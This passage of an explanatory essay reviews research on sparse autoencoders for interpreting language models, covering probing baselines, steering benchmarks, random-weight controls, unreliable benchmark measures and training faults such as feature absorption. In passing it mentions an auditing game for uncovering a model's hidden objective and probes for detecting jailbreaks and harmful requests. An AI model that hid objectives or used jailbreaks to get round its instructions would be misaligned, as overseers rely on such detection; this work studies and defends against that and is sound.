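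The third case involved probes that read a whole text instead of only its last token. Anthropic researchers had earlier reported that SAE probes of this kind slightly outperformed a baseline on one dataset. The SAE probes used the highest value of each latent anywhere in the text, and the baseline used the highest value of each entry in the raw activations. Taking the highest value is reasonable for a latent, which is meant to represent something, but a single activation entry usually means little by itself. When Kantamneni and colleagues let SAE probes read whole texts, the share of datasets on which SAEs won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then built a baseline that learns which tokens to pay attention to, and the share fell to 8.7%.

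Some advantage remained on a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, where a latent for bad grammar repeatedly disagreed with the labels. The researchers had three language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority disagreed with 25% of the labels. Logistic regression could also find wrongly labelled sentences, but the single latent was right about those sentences considerably more often. The latent and logistic regression had about the same accuracy over all sentences, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones. Even so, one might expect the latent to do better on wrongly labelled sentences, because it formed without labels and so could not learn their errors.

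SAEs were also more convenient because Neuronpedia, a website with ready-made descriptions of latents, made the flaws in the data much easier to find. The researchers doubted that their baseline trick would work if the flaw were only the second or third most useful clue, since an ordinary probe gives one direction and an SAE gives many.

The comparison somewhat favored the baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues allowed five kinds of baseline but only logistic regression for SAE probes, and they chose the model's layer 20 because the baselines did best there. A commenter on their post added that a model may have no direction at any layer for something like whether one sentence follows from another, which would also hurt a sparse probe more than a dense one. The researchers accept that even the model's true concepts might give a probe only a mild advantage. They also tried eight SAE designs from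 2023 and 2024. Newer designs did slightly better, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

They mention another group whose heavily modified SAE probes did beat baselines on safety-related data, though only baselines that read a single token. They reply that anyone who puts extra effort into the SAE should put as much into the baseline. Their study is strong evidence against using these SAEs to build a classifier, but much weaker evidence about whether latents match what a model is thinking.

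### Steering towards 500 concepts

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods at steering as well as detection. They tested two layers in each of the two- and nine-billion-parameter chat versions of Gemma 2, using 500 concepts per layer from Neuronpedia's descriptions of SAE latents. A language model wrote examples containing each concept. The supervised methods trained on 144 examples per concept, half of them positive, except that finetuning used only the positive half.

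To test steering, the researchers gave the model ordinary instructions while each method pushed it towards a concept. Another language model rated every response 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), a later study of the same benchmark, includes examples of this scoring. With a latent for alcohol turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned against drinking too much. The rater gave the response 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so the score was the harmonic mean, 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1), or 1.5. With a latent for China turned up, the model answered a question about what to see in Montgomery, Alabama,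 by recommending sights in Beijing. That response got 2 for the concept and 1 for fluency but 0 for the instruction, so its score was 0, whereas an ordinary average would have been 1.

Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the best on five instructions, and tested it on five others. These are the averages over both models and all layers:

| Method | Labelled examples? | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
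|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | No | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, finetuning that edits activations | Yes | – | 0.741 |
| Full finetuning (smaller model, 20 concepts) | Yes | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA, finetuning with small add-on weights | Yes | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | Yes | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Yes | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | No | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen using labels | Yes | 0.917 | 0.157 |
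| Linear probe | Yes | 0.940 | 0.098 |

(Difference in means subtracts the average activations without the concept from the average with it. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1 in the same paper.)

SAE steering averaged only 0.165. The smallest score above zero is 1, which a response gets for three ratings of 1, so at least five out of six responses scored zero. Simply asking the model to include the concept worked far better.

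The linear probe clearly beat SAEs at detecting harmful requests but was worse than SAEs at steering, so a strong baseline for one task can be weak for another. The detection task also seems to have been fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914.

When the researchers used labels to choose the latent for each concept, SAE detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917. In many cases, then, the SAE had a suitable latent, but its description was attached to a different one. Such mismatches can make the benchmark unfair to SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that picked out places in Italy almost perfectly, although its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". If a benchmark used that description as its concept, every supervised method would learn about researchers from the examples, while the SAE would have to steer towards researchers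 with a latent for Italy. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor descriptions explain at least part of the SAEs' poor results. But descriptions can't be the whole explanation, because steering did not improve along with detection.

### Choosing latents that steer

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) attributes this to how people usually choose latents. They look at the text that activates a latent, but a latent that responds to a concept may do little to make the model write about it. Amplifying a latent that responds to the word "primary" did nothing useful at moderate strength, and at high strength it made the model repeat "school" over and over. Amplifying a latent for hair, at the right strength, produced a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

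They measured this with an output score. For each latent, they listed the 20 tokens that its direction in the dictionary should promote most, then turned the latent up while the model continued the phrase "In my experience," and checked whether the most favoured of those tokens became likely. Latents with high output scores rarely scored high on responding to the same tokens in the input. Input latents were common in early layers and output latents in late ones. Choosing latents by how well they detect a concept, as Wu and colleagues had done with their labels, therefore selects for the wrong property, because steering depends on how a latent affects the output.

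On the AxBench concepts for the larger model, Arad and colleagues removed SAE latents with output scores below 0.1 and got steering scores of 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31. They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement over the SAE scores Wu and colleagues had reported, which were 0.191 and 0.140. But their scores without filtering were already 0.293 and 0.387, so filtering raised the score by a factor of about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The rest of the improvement came from differences in how the two groups ran the test.

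Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable rater may be responsible, since they used a different language model to rate the responses. Another likely cause is that they averaged each rating over a concept's test responses before taking the harmonic mean. Suppose one response gets 2 for the concept, 0 for the instruction and 2 for fluency, and another gets 0, 2 and 2. Scored separately, both get 0. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 1 and 2, for a score of 1.2. Averaging first can never lower a score. They also took the scores of the rival methods from the AxBench paper without rerunning them, so their finding that filtered SAEs beat ReFT-r1 at layer 31, by 0.470 to 0.401, is not secure.

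The filter also changes the task, because the filtered SAE could skip concepts it was bad at, while the supervised methods had to steer towards every concept on the list. In the wider sample of latents, a threshold of only 0.01 removed about 60%. Someone who just wants a few steerable concepts may not mind, but someone who needs a particular concept may find that the filter has removed it.

### A method rescued by labels

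Jørgensen and Hansen focused on the descriptions. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". For each latent and tag, they measured how well the latent's activity predicted the tag. They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with low output scores, and kept the 50 best matches. For each match, they tested 20 steering strengths on 20 instructions, choosing the strength separately each time.

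In results posted on several forums, SAE steering scored about level with LoRA's AxBench score but below prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 random latents with their Neuronpedia descriptions and got results largely consistent with the low AxBench scores, so their test procedure alone did not produce the improvement. Removing the output score from the procedure made only a modest difference, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the labels.

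They say AxBench used one steering strength for all latents, and they present choosing a strength for each latent as a correction. But Wu and colleagues' AxBench paper describes choosing the strength separately for each concept, so this probably does not explain the difference.

The comparison with LoRA is also less direct than it looks, because Jørgensen and Hansen tested their SAEs on Stack Exchange topics but used LoRA's old score on the original AxBench concepts. Prompting did better on the Stack Exchange topics, perhaps because a topic like baseball is easier to understand than many automatic descriptions, and LoRA might well have improved too. Easier topics may not fully explain the SAEs' improvement, though, since on the concept rating alone the SAEs nearly caught up with prompting, which they had not done with Neuronpedia's descriptions. Jørgensen and Hansen's attempt to repeat the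 result on a Llama model failed.

People valued SAEs partly because they need no labels, but these SAEs needed a large collection of tagged posts to steer well. The training was still unsupervised, and one tagged collection can supply descriptions for many latents. Anyone with posts tagged "baseball" could also use them to compute a difference in means or train a LoRA, though. The study doesn't show whether the SAE would outperform those methods, because it compares an SAE that had these labels with a LoRA that had different ones.

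The labels support a narrower claim, that the dictionary contains directions that make the model write about recognizable topics, many of which the automatic descriptions had obscured. This is useful to someone studying a model, because a latent that both responds to baseball and makes the model talk about baseball is probably not an accident of one dataset. Jørgensen and Hansen recommend SAEs mainly for this kind of research. They describe steering as controlled damage to the model and think that makes it less useful in products. Arad and colleagues provide more support for the claim that people can find good steering directions without labels, since their output score doesn't need any, although the gain they measured is smaller than they say.

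Some newer repairs depend even more on labels. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) confirms that picking the latents most strongly associated with a behaviour is not the best way to steer, and proposes adding latents that point in nearly the same direction as a probe. If a repair needs a probe, the comparison should include steering with the same labels but no SAE.

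### What a new baseline shows

Sometimes a method looks impressive for months until somebody finds a simple technique that does the same job. Marks argued that people should then draw two conclusions. The first is that the task was less impressive than they had thought, so success on it is weaker evidence for the method. The second is that interpretability techniques beat the alternatives on fewer tasks than they had thought, so interpretability as a whole matters less. The weight each conclusion deserves depends on the baseline.

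In the auditing game, SAEs were compared with searching the training data by meaning, which doesn't require looking inside the model. Marks took this almost entirely as a lesson about interpretability in general, because training data had turned out to be easier to understand by ordinary means than he had realized, and a better SAE would not change that. In the punctuation example, however, the researchers examined what the linear probe responded to. That is arguably interpretability too, so the credit mostly moves from SAEs to another technique in the same field.

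The deletion of gendered words affected his own work, an experiment in which he and his co-authors had switched off SAE latents for gender, a technique they called SHIFT. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* argued that the task was too simple to validate the technique. The post reports that a classifier trained on the biased data with the gendered words removed was 92.7% accurate on unbiased data. A classifier trained on unbiased data from the start, which should have been close to the best possible, was 89% accurate.

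Marks did not think this undermined his broader case for using interpretability when no data isolate the unwanted concept. Deleting words works for gender in short biographies because a few words carry most of the information, but it would not work for a model's habit of telling people what they want to hear. Still, Marks warned against dismissing the baseline for that reason, because SHIFT might also fail on that habit. In the essay *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, he wrote that he would worry that SHIFT is "fancy token deletion" until someone finds a task where deletion fails and SHIFT succeeds.

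That is a good test for other methods as well as SHIFT. A tie on an easy task cannot show whether two methods differ, so the next experiment should use a task where the simple technique is expected to fail for a known reason. If the method being tested still does no better, it deserves much less confidence.

### What a fair comparison reports

Marks distinguishes a fair fight, in which every technique gets the same information, from a no-holds-barred one. In the biography task, a rival in a fair fight may use only the biased data. In a no-holds-barred fight, it could collect new examples in which gender and profession are unrelated, and Marks says SHIFT would certainly lose. A fair fight is the better test of whether a method has found something real, and he thinks it is enough for that purpose. A developer choosing a tool needs the no-holds-barred comparison, because developers are free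 to use extra data.

Researchers reporting either comparison should therefore state what information each method had, including labels used only to choose a latent. They should also state where the concepts came from and whether any rule removed difficult ones before scoring. The AxBench list may have helped SAEs by containing only concepts that a person or program had matched to a latent, and hurt them where the match was wrong.

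Comparisons can easily leave out tuning effort. Wu and colleagues generated 140 responses per concept to choose and test a steering strength, while Jørgensen and Hansen generated 400 for each latent they kept. Prompting had no strength to tune, though a language model wrote the prompts. There may be ways to reduce the work for SAEs. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) found that the position of a latent's direction among its neighbours partly predicts, without running the model, how hard the latent is to steer. On one model, the position predicted whether a latent would respond at all but not how much steering the responsive ones needed, and the prediction was weaker in deep layers.

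Costs depend on how many concepts a person needs. AxBench's training examples cost less than $0.00006 each, so the 144 examples for one concept cost under a cent, and examples for 16,000 concepts would cost less than $140. Computing an output score for an SAE takes about six seconds per latent on one graphics processor, or more than a day for 16,000 latents. An SAE is therefore hard to defend as the cheap way to get steering directions for concepts people can already name, even if somebody else has paid to train it. SAEs can be cheaper when nobody knows what to look for. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* describes using them to find differences between two collections of text at a lower cost than having a language model propose and test them.

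The choice between methods can depend on access to the model, regardless of scores. Prompting works for anyone who can send text to a model, while SAE steering requires access to the activations and an SAE trained for that model and layer. No SAEs existed for the chat version of the smaller Gemma model, so Wu and colleagues used SAEs trained on the version before chat training, which may have lowered the SAEs' scores. However, users can sometimes use a jailbreak to make a model ignore its instructions. A developer who needs control that withstands jailbreaks might accept a lower AxBench score, but AxBench used ordinary instructions and did not measure resistance to jailbreaks.

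## Random controls and faulty measures

A baseline shows whether a simpler technique would have done as well. A random control tests whether the score depends on what the method learned. Researchers replace the supposedly learned part with something random and measure again. Suppose students who took a language course and people who never took it both answer 70% of the questions on a multiple-choice test correctly. The score is no evidence that the course worked, but the students may still have learned a lot, because the test may have been too easy or covered the wrong things.

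### The precedent of saliency maps

In the 2010s, many researchers explained image classifiers with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels behind a prediction. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how much the classifier's output would change if each pixel changed slightly. If a toy classifier computes *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ from two pixels, its gradient is (*w*₁, *w*₂), so a classifier with different weights would have a different map. Guided Backpropagation is a variant that sets negative values to zero at certain steps of the calculation. People often judged these maps by eye, and a map that traced a bird's outline looked like a good explanation of why the classifier had recognized a bird.

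In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced all of a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the top down. The gradient maps changed, but the Guided Backpropagation maps stayed almost the same throughout and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without learning anything.

In another test, the researchers shuffled the labels on the training images and had a network memorize the shuffled labels. The network could only guess on new images, yet Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of each handwritten digit. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans. If an explanation stays the same with randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis. They concluded that people can safely reject a method for any task that depends on something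 the method ignores.

Some other methods, which roughly multiply the gradient by the image, passed or failed depending on how the researchers compared the maps. The bird stayed visible in these maps even after the researchers had randomized much of the network, and the maps still resembled the originals when the comparison ignored whether a pixel counted for or against the prediction. When the comparison included this sign, the similarity fell to zero almost at once. For example, if three pixels change from 0, 5 and −8 to 0, −5 and 8, the map is the same when signs are ignored and the opposite when they are included. In pictures of white digits on black, the outline survives because the background pixels are zero, so multiplying them by the gradient still gives zero.

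The outcome also depends on the images. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, made pictures of two objects, such as a shape and a digit. They trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit, and left a third random. The right answer was known, since a good map should highlight whichever object decides the label. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object, and their maps for the trained networks looked different from those for the random one. This test gave no reason to prefer one method to the other. A photograph of a single bird is harder to judge, because a correct map and a mere outline would overlap heavily.

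*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) concludes that a method can fail a randomization test and still be sensitive to weights in other settings. The failure shows that, for some combinations of method and task, the structure of an untrained network is enough to produce pictures that look like explanations. This narrows the 2018 result without overturning it, because someone debugging a classifier of bird photographs still has a map that barely changes when the classifier's weights are randomized.

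### SAEs on random language models

In January 2025, Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied the same kind of control to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. In one version, they drew every weight at random but kept the average and spread of each trained weight table. In another, they also kept the learned embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the model. They also used the models before any training.

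Another control kept the trained weights but replaced every input token with fresh noise. Because the same word produced a different input each time it appeared, no SAE should find anything meaningful in this control.

To score the SAEs, the researchers sampled 100 latents from each one. A language model wrote a description of each latent in the usual way, then used it to judge whether the tokens marked in a set of passages were ones that activated the latent. Scores were similar for trained and random models, and far better than for the noise control. Standard reconstruction measures followed broadly the same pattern.

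The latents help explain this. In a model with random weights and learned embeddings, one latent responded to the word "tasks", and its description, which was about tasks, responsibilities and jobs, is accurate enough to predict when the latent is active. In a fully random model, a latent responded to the token "Stark", as in Starkville, Tony Stark and Stark Raving Solutions, but it had a nonsensical description about people or entities with authority over something.

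A random network can produce latents like these because it scrambles words without making them indistinguishable. If activations are a combination of a few directions, *x* = *Dz*, where most entries of *z* are zero, then multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*. The directions change, but the same few entries of *z* are active, and an SAE can still separate them. Heap and colleagues also found that a small random network can create sparse structure. SAEs fitted its output almost as well when its input was plain noise as when the input was sparse. They did not settle which effect matters more in language models.

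On this reading, SAEs find real structure, but much of it comes from the text rather than from anything the model learned. Garriga-Alonso instead blamed poor automatic labelling. The "Stark" example supports him, but the "tasks" example does not, because the test gives full marks for detecting a single word, so that latent would score well even with a perfect labeller. Better labelling might still raise the scores of trained models more than those of random ones, because trained models have more latents that are hard to describe.

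Heap and colleagues tried a measure that doesn't do this. For each latent, they worked out the share *pₜ* of its activity that fell on each token *t*, and computed the entropy:

*H* = −Σ *pₜ* log *pₜ*

A latent that responds only to "tasks" has an entropy of zero, while one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models the entropy rose in later layers, where one would expect more abstract concepts, while in random models it stayed low. The noise control also had high entropy, but its descriptions were poor. In the largest model, only the trained version had latents that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions, a difference that the average interpretability score did not show.

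The paper's conclusion changed between versions. An early version, titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, suggested that SAEs give limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. The later version states that the result does not imply that SAEs fail on trained models, only that high average scores are not enough to show that they succeed. The entropy results support the later conclusion, as does a test of an SAE with a very small dictionary and only four active latents. Its reconstructions were clearly worse, but its interpretability scores were about the same, so the scores could not distinguish good SAEs from bad ones even on a single model.

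### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model and randomized parts of the SAE instead. They began, though, with artificial activations made from a known list of features, each with its own direction. This avoided the usual problem that nobody knows a model's true concepts. They counted a feature as recovered if some direction in the dictionary had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

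When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, the SAEs in the main experiment captured 71% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 9% of the features, all of them common ones. This is possible because the loss does not measure whether latents match the true features, and the common features account for most of the variation.

Recovery depended on the SAE's design, however. Three of the four designs tested recovered between 7% and 9%, while TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest latents, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others almost none. It also did best on a more realistic artificial dataset. Korznikov and colleagues dismiss TopK's success as an artifact of simple data, because on real activations a partly random TopK SAE scored about as well as a trained one. That doesn't follow, because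 the scores could also be close if the measures don't capture the difference between the two.

For the tests on real activations, the researchers built three controls. One has random dictionary directions that never change, and learns only the encoder. Another has a random encoder and learns only the dictionary. The third learns both, but each dictionary direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These are the results for one SAE design, BatchTopK, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

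| SAE | Variation captured | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Random dictionary | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |
| Dictionary kept near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |

Probing measures how accurately one or five latents predict a labelled concept, and guessing scores 0.5. In causal editing, the researchers use latents to try to change one fact without changing others. For example, they try to make the model place Paris in Japan without affecting its answer about which language Parisians speak. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same.

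The researchers say that their controls match trained SAEs in interpretability, probing and causal editing, but no single control does so in this table. The random dictionary comes closest in probing but is far behind in editing. The dictionary kept near its starting point comes out ahead in editing but is well behind in probing with five latents. In the revised version of the paper, from November 2026, trained SAEs captured significantly more variation in all 30 comparisons with a control and did significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on one-latent probing and causal editing.

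Some of the ties in editing also mean little. An edit that changes nothing scores 0 for the intended fact and 1 for the others, so its average is 0.5. At layer 19 of the same model, the trained SAEs scored about 0.51 and the controls between 0.49 and 0.51, so probably none of them edited much. In a Llama model, one control captured no variation but still scored 0.485 in editing, against 0.527 for the trained SAE.

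The control that did best in editing is also much less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that its directions have practically no chance of lining up with a given true feature to within the permitted distance of 0.8, but they can still move a long way towards one. A direction can have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. This control could therefore still learn a lot, and is better described as a handicapped SAE than as a random one.

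The handicapped SAE had an average interpretability score of 0.88, against 0.90 for the trained one. With a random encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. That is a large drop, but 30% is still a lot for latents whose activation conditions were set by chance. The researchers suggest that the size of their SAEs is part of the reason. With 73,728 latents, some will match almost any concept by chance, and probing selects the best matches.

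This is good evidence that a high score on these tests is little help by itself in judging whether an SAE has found a model's concepts. It is much weaker evidence that training an SAE achieves nothing. Korznikov and colleagues describe the work as a contribution to better evaluation, "not a verdict on SAEs as a paradigm". They now recommend that anyone with a new SAE design run all three controls and report the gap on each measure separately.

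### Measures that cannot rank SAEs

If trained and partly random SAEs get similar scores, the measures may be at fault. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked six of the measures in SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs, and found that two of them failed badly.

Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) is based on SHIFT, the gender experiment by Marks and his co-authors. It measures how much of a classifier's bias disappears when researchers switch off the latents most associated with the unwanted concept. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) measures whether switching off the latents for one concept, such as a profession, damages a probe for that concept more than it damages probes for similar ones.

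When Chanin switched off 500 latents at a time, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, so a researcher who trusted them would have preferred an unfinished SAE. In tests on artificial data, Chanin included a perfect SAE built from the true features. At SCR's usual setting, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the perfect one. TPP scores at the usual setting were essentially uncorrelated with how closely an SAE's dictionary matched the true features.

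Other measures pointed in the right direction but were too noisy for small comparisons. Chanin ran each test five times on one SAE, changing only the random seed, and calculated how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is probably real. This threshold is about 3.93*s*, where *s* is the standard deviation across the five runs. It was 0.004 with one latent for the best probing test, which uses the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues, and 0.035 for an older probing test with five datasets. It was 0.083 for TPP with 50 latents, almost as large as the SAE's average score of 0.094.

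Noise like this hides real improvements as easily as it creates false ones. TPP with 50 latents had a standard deviation of 0.021, so the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.03. If the noise follows a bell curve, a new design that truly improves the score by 0.02 will still score lower than the old one about a quarter of the time. A change that does nothing will appear to improve the score by at least 0.02 about as often. A team therefore learns little from either a good or a disappointing result on such a measure.

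Chanin also found this problem in practice after training four variants of an SAE three times each, with a single setting changed between variants. Only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction. On nine others, a different variant scored best in each of the three runs, so someone who trained each variant once would have picked a winner more or less at random.

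Reconstruction error separated the SAEs most clearly, but it can still be the wrong measure, since some SAEs rebuilt artificial activations well while missing most of the features. Probing was more relevant and tracked the match with true features reasonably well, but its scores saturated near the maximum. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE could detect single features with over 99% accuracy, although their scores for matching the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin could not check the interpretability and causal-editing measures this way, because they need real language.

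These results also weaken the evidence for one of the apparent ties between trained and partly random SAEs. In one-latent probing, the trained SAE and the random dictionary differed by 0.029, which is less than the 0.035 threshold Chanin calculated for the five-dataset test on the same layer of the same model, though with a different SAE. The threshold does not apply exactly, because Korznikov and colleagues averaged over several runs, but a gap this small on this test does not show that the two are equal. Running the same controls on the 113 datasets would give a much clearer answer.

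The DeepMind team scored its experiment on harmful requests against labelled prompts, so faulty measures do not explain the SAEs' failure to detect those requests. Faulty measures matter more for judging whether SAEs have been improving. Researchers choose between designs based on small gains in scores on these measures. Some of those gains were probably noise, and some abandoned designs may have been better than they looked.

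### Dropping the method or replacing the measure

A failed control is a good reason to drop a method for a particular use if that use depends on the learned part and the output itself stays the same without it. Guided Backpropagation failed in this way as a tool for debugging ordinary image classifiers. A better way of scoring the maps could not have helped, because they hardly differed.

If a method's outputs differ from a random control's and only the scores are the same, researchers should discard the measure before the method. Latents from trained and random language models were visibly different, and entropy showed a difference that the interpretability score did not. Before treating a tie as evidence against a method, researchers should check that the measure gives a high score to something known to be good and a low score to something known to be bad. SCR failed this check when it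 ranked imperfect SAEs above a perfect one, so it should not count for or against SAEs.

If a measure passes the check and the trained method still does no better than chance, even after researchers repeat the test often enough to detect small differences, they should stop using the method for whatever the measure represents. If this happens for every use people care about, they should drop the method altogether. The evidence on SAEs falls well short of this, since trained SAEs beat the controls in most comparisons, though often by less than their supporters would have expected.

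The most useful further test would add random controls to the discovery tasks where SAEs have their best results. Researchers could run another auditing game, give some teams a trained SAE and others a partly random one, and count how often each group finds the hidden objective. They could also use both kinds of SAE to generate hypotheses about text, and count how many hold up on new data. Discovery tasks are especially prone to lucky findings, because a dictionary with tens of thousands of latents will contain some that happen to correlate with clicks on a headline. If the random SAEs led to as many correct discoveries as the trained ones, there would be little case left for SAEs as a discovery tool. The near-ties on existing benchmarks would mostly be a reason to replace the benchmarks if the trained SAEs led to clearly more.

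## Whether the fault lies in the method or the implementation

A strong baseline and a sound measure can show that a method did badly, but not why. When DeepMind's sparse probes fell behind on new jailbreaks, the fault might have been in SAEs in general, the training recipe for these SAEs, the text the team trained them on, the layer it chose, or the assumption that harmful intent combines a few simpler concepts.

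This is an instance of the Duhem–Quine problem. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that physicists never test a hypothesis alone, because they can derive a prediction only by adding assumptions about their instruments, the conditions of the experiment and other parts of physics. If a theory and its added assumptions together imply a result that does not appear, it follows only that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false. In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine went further and argued that people can hold on to any statement, whatever they observe, if they change enough of their other beliefs.

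Astronomers have been right to blame an assumption in one case and wrong in a similar-looking one, and only further investigation showed which was which. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, Urbain Le Verrier blamed an unseen planet instead of Newton's theory of gravity, and observers found Neptune in 1846 close to where he had said it would be. He later explained a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit the same way, but nobody ever found that planet, and Newton's theory turned out to be at fault.

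With a disappointing alignment method, researchers can investigate further in four ways.

Researchers can repair the suspected part and rerun the same test. DeepMind's team did this when it finetuned its SAEs on real chats, which closed about half the gap to the dense probe. So the training text was part of the problem, and something else explains the rest.

Researchers can test the method on an artificial problem with known answers. If it fails there even with every setting right, a better training recipe is unlikely to fix it. But the method may succeed there and still fail on real models, because the artificial problem may leave out whatever makes real problems hard.

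Another option is to vary the implementation across designs, sizes, models and random seeds. A fault that shows up in every version probably lies in the method, unless the versions share some assumption that nobody thought to change.

The strongest way to show that the fault lies in the method is a proof that covers every implementation. Such a proof applies to any future version that meets its assumptions. But people often later conclude more from a theorem than it proves.

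### Faults that better training can repair

One well-known fault of SAEs is feature absorption, in which a specific latent encodes a general concept on some inputs in place of that concept's own latent. Suppose the concepts "starts with L" and "lion" have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that the word "lion" produces the activations (1, 1). Two separate latents, each at strength 1, reconstruct this exactly, and their strengths sum to 2. A lion latent that points halfway between the two directions reconstructs (1, 1) by itself at a strength of about 1.41. The reconstruction is just as good and the sparsity penalty is smaller, so training favours the lion latent that has absorbed "starts with L". The general latent then stays at zero for "lion", and anyone using it to find words that start with L will miss "lion" without warning.

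More data should not fix this, because the penalty favours absorption no matter how often the word appears. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million, and found that those trained on less data often showed less absorption.

Changing the loss does help. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) did so in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. A Matryoshka SAE contains several nested dictionaries, and its loss adds up their reconstruction errors:

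loss = Σₘ ‖*x* − *x̂*₍ₘ₎‖²

Here *x̂*₍ₘ₎ is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents alone, and the sum runs over a few values of *m*. If "starts with L" belongs to the smallest dictionary and "lion" does not, the smallest dictionary must reconstruct the activations for "lion" without a lion latent. Its reconstruction is best when "starts with L" is active, so the general latent has to respond to "lion" too.

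Smith and colleagues called Matryoshka SAEs a fairly incremental change that seemed to have made substantial progress on absorption, so absorption looks fixable. But we can't tell from this whether absorption caused the failure on harmful requests. That would require testing Matryoshka SAEs on the same prompts.

Another candidate is a setting called L0, the average number of latents active at once. Researchers usually treat it as a matter of taste, since fewer active latents are easier to read and more give a better reconstruction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argued in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value and that most SAEs are set below it.

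Suppose, for example, that legal text has the direction (1, 0) and Latin phrases have the direction (0, 1). Of every ten Latin phrases, eight occur in legal text, giving the activations (1, 1), and two occur elsewhere, giving (0, 1). An SAE with the correct dictionary but only one active latent can represent only one of the two concepts when they occur together, so its squared error is 1 on each of those eight phrases, or 8 in total. Tilting the Latin latent to (0.6, 0.8) reduces the error to 0.04 on each of the eight phrases in legal text and raises it to 0.36 on each of the other two, for a total of 1.04. Training therefore favors a "Latin" latent that is partly about law. If the SAE can use two latents at once, the correct dictionary has no error, while the tilted one still has an error of 0.72 from the two phrases outside legal text.

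Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same thing with five artificial features, two of which were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned them perfectly. They started another SAE from the correct dictionary but set its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away from that dictionary. Each latent mixed in a bit of any feature that tended to occur with its own, and a negative amount of any feature that tended not to. Since most pairs of topics in real text rarely occur together, a latent for French poetry might include a small negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

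The next experiment used 50 features, with 11 active on average. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary. Anyone comparing the two in the usual way, by reconstruction at a given sparsity, would have rejected the correct one. Too high an L0 also caused mixing, but many latents stayed correct, whereas too low an L0 damaged all of them.

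Nobody knows the true number of active concepts in a language model, so the two researchers looked for a sign that latents were mixing concepts. In a good dictionary, most directions are unrelated to any given activations, so the activations should project only weakly onto them. Mixed latents overlap with many inputs. In Gemma 2 2B and a small Llama model, this overlap rose sharply when L0, the average number of latents active at once, fell below about 200. Sparse probes also did best at around that L0. Many publicly available SAEs have an L0 under 100.

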